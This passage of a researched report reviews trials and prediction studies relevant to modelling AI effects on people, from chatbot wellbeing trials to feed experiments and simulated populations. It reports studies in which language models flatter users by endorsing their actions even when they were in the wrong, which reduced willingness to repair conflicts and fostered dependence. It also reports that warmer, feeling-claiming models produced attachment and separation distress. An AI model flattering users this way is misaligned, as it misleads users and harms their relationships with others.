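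An assistant's developers could survey users in the same way, for example by asking every three months whether they are glad they followed its advice. For the angry message, the developers would also need to ask the colleague, who may never have used the assistant and so may have no account through which the developers could reach them.

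## Randomised trials of effects on wellbeing and relationships

In the trials below, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a chatbot, a style of reply or a version of a feed. They then compared the groups' answers to questions about outcomes that platform logs don't record, such as loneliness or the wish to make peace with a colleague. A world model of social outcomes should predict the same differences between the groups.

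### Weeks of conversation with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who talked with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

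Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how four weeks without one would have compared. It could also have missed small differences. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes is uncertain by about ±0.15 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.)

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited more people and varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B. Participants were asked to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished. The versions ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", meaning that the model joked, claimed to have feelings and signalled that it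 cared about the user. The researchers set how relationship-seeking each version was by adding a steering vector, a fixed direction in the model's internal signals, multiplied by a dose between −1 and +1. The table compares the versions with a positive dose to those with a negative one.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0 to 100) | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
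| How likeable it was (0 to 100) | +5.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | +0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Mood straight after a conversation (points) | +2.5 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health after a month (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after a month (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

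Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health combines loneliness and social connections. People enjoyed the warmer versions more and wanted more of that kind of company, but were no better or worse off after a month. Sadness at the end of conversations, which the study calls separation distress, was 6.0 points higher with the warmer versions.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5, and people reacted less well to the warmest version. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of 0.28, which is in the range where more warmth still increased both liking and attachment.

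Kirk and colleagues also assigned the topic of conversation. People who talked about emotional and personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed UK politics (−0.06 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to −0.01). That could mean that emotional conversations did harm or that political ones did good. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had a single conversation, the emotional group was about the same and the political group was better off, which favours the second explanation. But the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

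### Chatbots compared with other activities

Trials with a non-chatbot group test more directly whether talking to a chatbot is good or bad for people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. However, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49). The chatbot could have encouraged them to seek company or left them wanting it. With around 90 people in each group, a simple comparison is uncertain by almost ±0.3 standard deviations, so this null result rules out a much narrower range of effects than the one from Kirk and colleagues.

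UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a 2026 trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting daily with an unfamiliar student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did and students felt less negative after talking to it than after journaling.

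The comparison may have favoured the human partners somewhat. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that in one study with this design, the human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand, and it was unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The review also cites more favourable results, including a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented AI companion improved college students' emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not get the app. One such app, Flourish, which *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested in a randomised trial at several institutions, follows conversations with short exercises drawn from research on wellbeing. A trial that compares such an app with no app cannot separate the effects of the exercises from those of the conversations.

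*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which followed people for a week, shows why some comparison group is needed. Loneliness fell in the chatbot group, but it also fell significantly in the control group, possibly because participants took the daily questions as a sign that someone cared. The chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the control group after their session on four of the seven days. A model trained only on the chatbot users' records would attribute the whole decline to the chatbot.

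### Heavy use and loneliness

Most of the alarming figures about chatbots and loneliness come from non-randomised comparisons. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The trial assigned the versions at random but let people choose how much to use them, so this finding is a correlation. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more, just as loneliness influenced the choice of reply in the invented log in the third section.

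Longer-term surveys have the same problem, although they can at least establish what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a survey in which Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn questioned 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year. It reports that even small increases in chatbot use were associated with greater loneliness.

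Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the effects of stable differences between people, such as lifelong shyness, but not the effects of events. For example, a break-up in March could lead to both more chatbot use in April and more loneliness in July. Also, almost two thirds of participants in the Character.AI survey never returned. The study corrects for this statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about who left.

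The randomised and correlational findings are compatible. Being assigned a warmer chatbot for ten minutes a day may have no measurable effect, while hours of freely chosen use may crowd out time with other people. Equally, heavy use may be only a symptom. A planner has to distinguish these cases, because limiting use would help if it crowds out other people but might take away a comfort if it is a symptom.

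### Agreement from an assistant and the repair of a conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments closest to the case of the angry message, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

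Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such agreement. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table shows the effect of agreement compared with criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

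| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being in the right (95% interval) | Willingness to repair the conflict (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

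Repair here means apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. The effect was much smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. The interval in the live experiment implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so agreement reduced willingness to repair by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. That is still a large effect for one conversation, several times the largest effect on emotional health consistent with Kirk and colleagues' data for a month of warmer chat.

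Participants also wrote letters to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement. Neither using a neutral tone nor labelling the reply as coming from an AI significantly changed the effect on willingness to repair. One possible mechanism is that the agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

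The experiments compared agreeing replies with critical ones and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The gap of 0.49 might therefore come from agreement making people less conciliatory, from criticism making them more so, or from both. This hardly matters for an assistant choosing between the two replies, but it means the gap alone can't show that AI use damages relationships, because people who consult no AI may have fallen anywhere in between. Repair is also not always right. Some people who recall a quarrel were treated badly, and an assistant doesn't help them by persuading them to apologise.

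Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and letters after a single session, but not whether anyone apologised. Some evidence suggests that people do act on AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to repeated use. It reports five studies with a total of 3,075 participants, including a three-week study with a census-representative US sample. Over the three weeks, people became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. They also reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. In the angry-message example, this would add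 a second route to harm. Besides affecting the current quarrel, the assistant may, after some weeks, affect whom the sender asks for advice about the next one.

### Feeds

Academic researchers working with Meta ran the largest randomised feed experiments around the US election of November 2020. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned about 23,400 Facebook users and 21,400 Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranked one for three months. The chronological feed greatly reduced the time users spent on both platforms and increased the share of political and untrustworthy content they saw, but it did not significantly change polarisation or political knowledge.

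During the same period, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered attitude measures. Meta introduced emergency ranking measures around the election, which complicates these results because the feed used for comparison was not quite the usual one.

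Another part of the project paid people to deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who did so for six weeks before the election with people who did so for only one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook trial (about 20,000 users) and by 0.041 in the Instagram trial (about 16,000 users). These effects are small, given that participants switched off the whole service.

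Later experiments changed the order of posts without the platform's cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension during the 2024 campaign that intercepted their X feed in batches of 35 posts. A classifier identified the political posts, and the system moved those expressing hostility to the other party up or down. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had warmed by a little over two points on a 100-point scale among people shown fewer hostile posts, and cooled by a similar amount among those shown more.

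Two differences between the experiments may explain why ten days of re-ranking changed attitudes when three months of a chronological feed did not. A chronological feed alters what people see in many ways at once, some of which may cancel out, whereas the extension targeted hostile posts. The ten-day experiment could also have picked up a reaction that would later fade. To reproduce both results, a world model would have to represent the content of posts, not just whether the feed was ranked.

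*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five re-ranking methods on Facebook, X and Reddit over several months. Each method was assigned to a seventh of the participants, and the remaining two sevenths were the control group. The paper reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. The trial also shows how hard it is to keep people in a long experiment. Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey in the summer of 2024, 9,386 kept the browser extension for at least a week and 5,294 still had it on 10 January. If some people remove the extension because a calmer feed bores them, those who remain are no longer comparable with the control group, even though assignment was random.

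### What a model would have to reproduce

Effects change over time, and in different directions for different outcomes. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. A model trained on first sessions that assumed a constant advantage would predict 220 extra points over twenty sessions, but the reported average of 7.4 points per session gives 148. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. A straight line fitted to the four weeks would therefore treat a reaction to the study ending as a continuing trend.

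Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether they came to like the model more or less and whether their distress at parting from it grew. For 23 per cent, liking fell while distress grew, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. That share means little by itself, because sorting people by two noisy trends would put about a quarter in each group even if nothing had changed. The randomised comparison is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 people assigned a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, and for every 11 if they also had emotional conversations.

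Average effects can hide such a minority. Suppose the one person in 23 lost half a standard deviation of emotional health and nobody else changed. The average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the trial's interval of ±0.05. A model could therefore predict the average user correctly and still be wrong about the users a developer most needs to protect. The effect of sycophancy on repair seems not to be confined to a minority, because Cheng and colleagues found it across personalities, demographic groups and levels of experience with AI.

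In several trials, immediate ratings were misleading or uninformative about how the AI affected people. In the live experiment on conflicts, participants rated the agreeable model's replies 0.46 points higher (interval 0.27 to 0.66) and their own likelihood of returning 0.61 points higher (0.33 to 0.88), although they had become less willing to repair the conflict. Most people in the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic AI when they could choose, because it made them feel most understood. The students were in a better mood after talking to Sam, but this did not lead to less loneliness.

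These trials provide the least evidence about people who never used the system. All the reported outcomes, including those about relationships, come from the people assigned to a condition. Participants in the three-week sycophancy study were less satisfied with their social interactions, but we don't know whether their friends noticed a change or were less satisfied too. The letters are the closest evidence, because the other person in the conflict would have received them. Agreement led to about 25 fewer apologies or admissions of fault per hundred conflicts, but no recipients read the letters and answered a questionnaire.

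The feed experiments similarly miss effects that spread between users. Suppose a calmer feed reduces a user's hostility by 0.02 standard deviations, and having friends with calmer feeds reduces it by another 0.10. A trial that changes the feed of one user in a thousand will detect only the 0.02, although changing everyone's feed would reduce hostility by 0.12. To measure the other 0.10, researchers need to randomise whole groups.

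### From weeks to years

A null result over four weeks can imply different things about a longer period, depending on how the effect develops. For example, the interval from Kirk and colleagues allows a loss in emotional health of at most 0.05 standard deviations.

| Assumed time course | Largest long-run loss compatible with the trial |
|---|---|
| Levels off, half of the effect within a month | 0.11 |
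| Keeps growing at the same rate for a year | 0.65 |
| Levels off, half of the effect within a year | 0.97 |

The trial nearly rules out serious average harm from warmth if people adjust within weeks, but it rules out very little if harm builds up as friendships lapse. Longer studies would help show which is the case. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes one that measured students in China after one, three and five months. That is a long period for a chatbot study, but still short compared with how long friendships last.

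Removing a system may also fail to undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed made users' political opinions more conservative, but the reverse switch had no comparable effect. Users had followed new accounts because of the ranked feed, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The 2020 experiments turned ranking off for people who had used it for years, so their null results are compatible with an effect that occurred long before the trial began.

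## How well life outcomes and collective outcomes have been predicted

A trial can show that agreeable replies make people less willing, on average, to repair a conflict. Predicting whether a particular sender and colleague will still be on good terms in six months is a different task. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of prediction on other outcomes, such as school grades, births and the popularity of songs. Poor predictions may result from a weak model, missing data, or chance events that nobody could have foreseen. Better models or more data would help with the first two but not the third.

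### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that the organisers held in 2017 using the data from age 15, before outside researchers had access to them. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, material hardship, eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. In total, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

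The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the training average for everyone),

so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. An R² of 0.19 means that the typical error (the root mean square) is only 10 per cent smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every child.

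A regression with four variables was only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. An expert chose the variables, which were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them hardly helped. The teams also tended to make poor predictions for the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes. A poor choice of algorithm is therefore unlikely to have been the main problem.

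A model with a low R² can still provide useful information, especially about rare events. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), 6 per cent of families in the training data had experienced eviction. Suppose half of all families have a 2 per cent risk, the other half have a 10 per cent risk, and a model knows every family's risk exactly. Its R² would be only 0.03, because most families in the high-risk half keep their homes too. But an agency deciding which families to help would want to know that one group's risk is five times the other's.

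### Why similar children had different grades

To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, many of them with a child whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E[Y | X])²].

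Here X is everything recorded about a child, Y is the outcome and f̂(X) is the prediction. The first part is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among children with identical records. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and their true average outcome. For example, if children with the same record have an average grade of 2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the model predicts 3.0, the expected squared error is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. A perfect model would predict 2.8 and still have an expected squared error of 0.36.

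The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error:

- **Later events.** Bella's father died after the age-nine survey, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school from the basement for one term, where he often played video games. His average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered after his mother made him come upstairs.
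- **Facts that the survey did not record.** An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Lola's average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.
- **Facts that it recorded too coarsely.** Hennessey chose the lowest of four answers about how close she felt to her mother, "not very close". That answer did not distinguish ordinary distance from a home where her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

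These explanations came after the outcome, and a family can usually find a reason for good or bad grades. The interviewers who led the conversations did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which reduces the risk of leading questions but does not prevent explanations made up in hindsight.

Collecting more data can mean adding families or asking each family more questions. Adding families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking more questions could reduce irreducible error, but the model would then have more to learn. Even 1,000 variables and all their pairwise combinations amount to 500,500 parameters, and the competition had 2,121 families for training. An assistant that records more about every user faces the same trade-off, and it still can't record future events, such as the colleague receiving a job offer next month.

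### More outcomes, larger records and language models

Because six outcomes could be an unlucky selection, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a single-variable regression was 0.01. These results are preliminary and come from half of the sample.

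The more predictable outcomes included things that tend to persist, such as household income (0.53) and whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent (0.63). Outcomes about other people, such as friends, partners and neighbours, had a median of 0.00. Scales that combine several questions were predicted somewhat better than other outcomes (0.06 against 0.02), probably because the noise in individual answers partly cancels out. Developers who want to predict trust between colleagues would therefore probably do better to measure it with several questions.

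Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues conclude that accurate individual predictions are possible with sufficiently detailed data. Their paper, *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), presents life2vec, a transformer that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text. They trained it on Danish records of health, work, income and residence from 2008 to 2015, then used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the following four years. It scored 0.41 on a corrected correlation measure on which 1 is perfect, 11 per cent better than the baselines.

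That conclusion seems too strong. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Christina Silcox of the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy puts little trust in the individual predictions, though she sees this as a limit of the field, not a fault in the study. Predicting death within four years, partly from diagnoses, is also very different from predicting a teenager's grades six years later. The best model in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) predicted age at death with an R² of 0.013, using only basic social and demographic data.

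Giving different methods the same task is a fairer test of large records. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part used a survey, and the other used government registers covering the whole population. Models were scored on F1, which combines the share of people who had a child in that period that a model identified with the share of its positive predictions that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

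| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| Simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Model using only people's stated intentions | 0.64 | Not applicable |
| Fine-tuned language model | Not entered | 0.57 |
| Transformer trained on life sequences | Not entered | 0.57 |
| Best model, an ensemble of decision trees | 0.76 | 0.59 |
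| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The survey scores are higher partly because births were more common in that sample. But when the researchers tested both winning models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors. Asking a thousand people whether they intended to have a child helped predict births more than administrative records on millions did. An assistant could likewise learn more by asking the sender whether they want to make peace than from months of usage logs.

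Sivak and colleagues estimated the highest score a model could reach by simulating people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Chance decided when couples conceived, whether a pregnancy led to a birth, and whose contraception failed. Even a model that knew everything about these simulated people except the chance events could not reach a perfect score of 1. The real models scored well below this ceiling, so they also lacked information, or other kinds of chance, such as break-ups and lost jobs, affected real births. Adding data on more than about 100,000 people from the registers improved predictions only marginally, which suggests that sample size was not the main limit.

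The competition took place in 2024, so its language model is old. More recent work is more favourable to language models. *LifeSentence* (2026) trains a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people and reports better results than traditional models across 18 tasks. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that language models predict these outcomes from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, with accuracy close to or better than predictions from genetic data or expert assessment. Essays may contain information that survey questions miss, and an assistant has plenty of text from its users. Neither result shows that a model can predict events such as a father's death or a move to the basement.

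### The same songs in eight worlds

In all these studies, each life happens only once, so nobody can see how differently it might have gone. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running several copies of the same music market. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this second group to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting from zero.

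In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices more prominent. The researchers measured inequality by how much the songs' shares of downloads differed within a world, and unpredictability by how much each song's share differed between worlds.

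Both were higher when people could see the counts, and higher still in the second experiment. Songs that did well among people who chose independently rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The populations and songs were the same in every world, so knowing more about either could not have explained why the results differed between worlds.

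A simple model with invented numbers shows how copying can have this effect. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each. If 1,000 visitors choose independently at random, a song's share will differ between two worlds by about 2 percentage points on average. If each visitor instead copies a randomly chosen earlier download, the average difference is about 33 points, and in one world out of five, one song ends up with more than 90 per cent of the downloads. Someone who saw only one of these worlds might easily conclude that the winning song was better. The copying process is the same as in the habit model in the section on formal reasons.

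The real effect was weaker because people also followed their own taste. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it. Coworkers also watch each other, so a team's habits may depend on who happened to react first, even if a model describes each member accurately.

### A ceiling for cascades

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used data on 852 million tweets to predict how often people would share a link on Twitter, using only what was known before the first post. Content features alone gave an R² below 0.05. Adding how widely the user's earlier posts had spread raised R² to 0.42, and to 0.48 for tweets with complete data. The spread of earlier posts alone predicted sharing almost as well as all the features together.

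They then simulated cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users, repeating each starting situation 1,000 times. Here they could give the predictor perfect knowledge of who posted first and how contagious the content was, so any remaining error was due to chance in the spread.

| What the simulation assumes | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|
| All content equally contagious, predictor knows everything | 0.93 |
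| Contagiousness varies by 15 per cent, predictor knows everything | 0.60 |
| All content equally contagious, predictor's estimate is off by about 30 per cent | Below 0.6 |

The first two rows assume an average of 0.2 new shares per share, and the third assumes 0.3. More varied content lowers the ceiling because it includes more highly contagious posts, whose cascades are larger and harder to predict. Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are probably close to the R² of 0.48 they achieved. Their conclusion is plausible but not established, because the ceiling comes from a simplified model of how posts spread and R² depends heavily on a few very large cascades.

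A cascade's growth is easier to predict once the cascade has begun. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) reports strong results for predicting further growth after a cascade has reached a given size. A planner that observes each real outcome and plans again has the same advantage. It can notice that a quarrel is spreading after it has sent a reply, but it has to choose that reply without this information.

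### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

Planning for people may still work despite these results, because a planner only has to rank its actions correctly, as in the robot-arm experiments. To do that, it needs to predict how the actions' outcomes differ, not the level of each outcome. Much of what makes an outcome unpredictable, such as an illness or a job offer, would happen whichever reply the assistant gave, so it doesn't affect the difference.

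Suppose relationship quality after a month, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 20 points, and suggesting a talk raises it by 4 points compared with writing the angry message. If an assistant gives each reply to half of its users, the reply a user got would explain only 1 per cent of the variance in outcomes (R² = 0.01). A random user from the group that got the suggestion would do better than a random user from the other group only 56 per cent of the time. Yet a trial with 1,000 people in each group would estimate the effect to within about 1.8 points, and always suggesting a talk would make the average 4 points higher than always writing the message.

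Value, as defined in the first section, is an expected sum of rewards, so a world model that gives the correct probabilities can support the best choice even when its R² is near zero. Irreducible error limits how well the best choice turns out in any one case, while learning error can lead to the wrong choice. Averages can also be far more predictable than individual cases. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of Twitter cascades that predicted average sizes with an R² of 0.98 but individual sizes with an R² of only 0.34. Lundberg and colleagues advise decision makers to care less about accuracy and more about whether decisions based on a prediction improve people's lives.

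High accuracy on life outcomes isn't good evidence that a model can plan, either. A model could achieve an R² of 0.5 from last month's relationship quality alone. If it predicted the same result whichever reply the AI gave, it couldn't help choose between replies. Tests in which language models forecast the results of experiments come closer to measuring what a planner needs.

As with the chatbot trials, the argument is weaker if a minority of users are harmed despite the average gain. The average gain would also be 4 points if 80 per cent of users gained 10 points and the other 20 per cent lost 20. Suggesting a talk to everyone would then harm one user in five. An assistant that could suggest a talk only to the users who would benefit would achieve an average gain of 8 points, but it would have to predict individual effects, which nobody can observe directly because each user gets only one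 of the two replies.

The argument is weaker still when a small difference can change a group's later course, because later events then no longer cancel out. Suppose a new team has settled one disagreement by talking and one by carefully drafted messages, and settles each later one by the method used in a randomly chosen earlier case. If the assistant's advice decides the third disagreement, the long-run share settled by talking will average 67 per cent after a suggestion to talk and 33 per cent otherwise. In a team that has already settled 100 disagreements, half by each method, the same advice changes the average long-run share by only 1 percentage point. A trial in established teams would therefore underestimate the effect in new ones by a factor of about 33. In threshold models, where people act once enough others have, one person's choice can lead the whole group to act.

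The average is also less informative about any single team. Even among new teams that the assistant advises to talk, a quarter end up settling most disagreements in writing. Across thousands of separate teams, a developer could still measure the average effect and benefit from it. If all users influence one another, as on a platform where everyone sees the same download counts, there is only one history to observe, and the developer can't find the average from it.

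## Simulated populations compared with real ones

A developer can observe only one history of a real platform but can rerun a simulated population as often as the budget allows. In the newest simulations, a language model plays every member of the population. Researchers run the same population under two policies, such as two versions of an assistant, and compare the results. How well the comparison applies to real people depends on how closely the simulated members behave like them, which researchers have checked much more thoroughly for single survey answers than for months of interaction.

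### Building a population and running it forward

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the general design to B = f(P, E), where P is the population, E the environment, B the resulting behaviour, and f the rule that turns a person and a situation into an action. In most recent systems f is a prompted language model, but it can also be a hand-written formula. The behaviour then changes the environment according to Eₜ₊₁ = g(Eₜ, Bₜ), and the next step begins. Repeating these steps produces a rollout in a world model that researchers have assembled by hand around a language model.

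In practice, the work has five steps:

1. Write a profile for each agent, based on a census, a survey, an interview or the researcher's imagination.
2. Decide what each agent remembers.
3. Set the rules of interaction: who is active when, whose messages they see, and which actions they can choose.
4. Let the active agents act, update the environment, and repeat.
5. At a chosen moment, copy the whole simulation, change one thing in the copy, and run both versions forward several times.

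A researcher could simulate a team of five in which one member asks an assistant to write an angry message to a colleague. Before the assistant responds, the researcher copies the simulation. The assistant writes the message in one version and suggests a talk in the other. After eight simulated weeks, the researcher counts how often the two colleagues still work together in each version. More runs reduce the random variation in this count, but they don't correct a mistake that all the runs share.

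The usual design for memory comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues described a simulated town with 25 characters. Each character kept a list of observations in plain English. Before acting, it scored its memories for recency, importance and relevance to the situation, and retrieved those with the highest totals. A month-old quarrel with a colleague might score 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 when the colleague's name comes up, and this morning's coffee 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so the character would think of the quarrel. When enough important observations had accumulated, the language model also wrote general conclusions from them, which the researchers called reflections. A reflection such as "she doesn't respect my time" could turn one angry message into a lasting attitude.

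The town became famous because one character's plan for a Valentine's Day party spread by word of mouth and five other characters turned up. Human raters judged how believable the characters were, but the researchers did not compare the town with a real one. Since then, researchers have simulated populations of up to a million agents and have increasingly built them from real data.

### Survey answers

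The easiest test is whether an agent gives the same answers as a particular person at about the same time. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as that person. They compared the model's answers with the person's own.

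The agents matched about 69 per cent of these answers. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their first answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the normalised accuracy, 0.85. An agent with this score therefore still gets about three answers in ten wrong. Agents given only a person's demographic details scored 0.71, so the interviews closed about half of the gap between 0.71 and 1.

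The normalisation treats every changed answer as noise. If someone was furious with a colleague in the first week and had made up with them by the third, the change lowers that person's consistency and so raises the agent's normalised score, even though a model of relationships would have to predict that change.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested groups instead of individuals. They combined 20 datasets of real answers, from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and asked 45 language models to predict what share of a group had picked each option. The score is

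S = 100 × (1 − d(people, model) / d(people, uniform)),

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, and "uniform" means equal shares for all options. Suppose 70 per cent of a group say yes to a yes-or-no question. The uniform guess is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 58 per cent is off by 12, which gives a score of 40. (The benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people's answers are themselves evenly split.)

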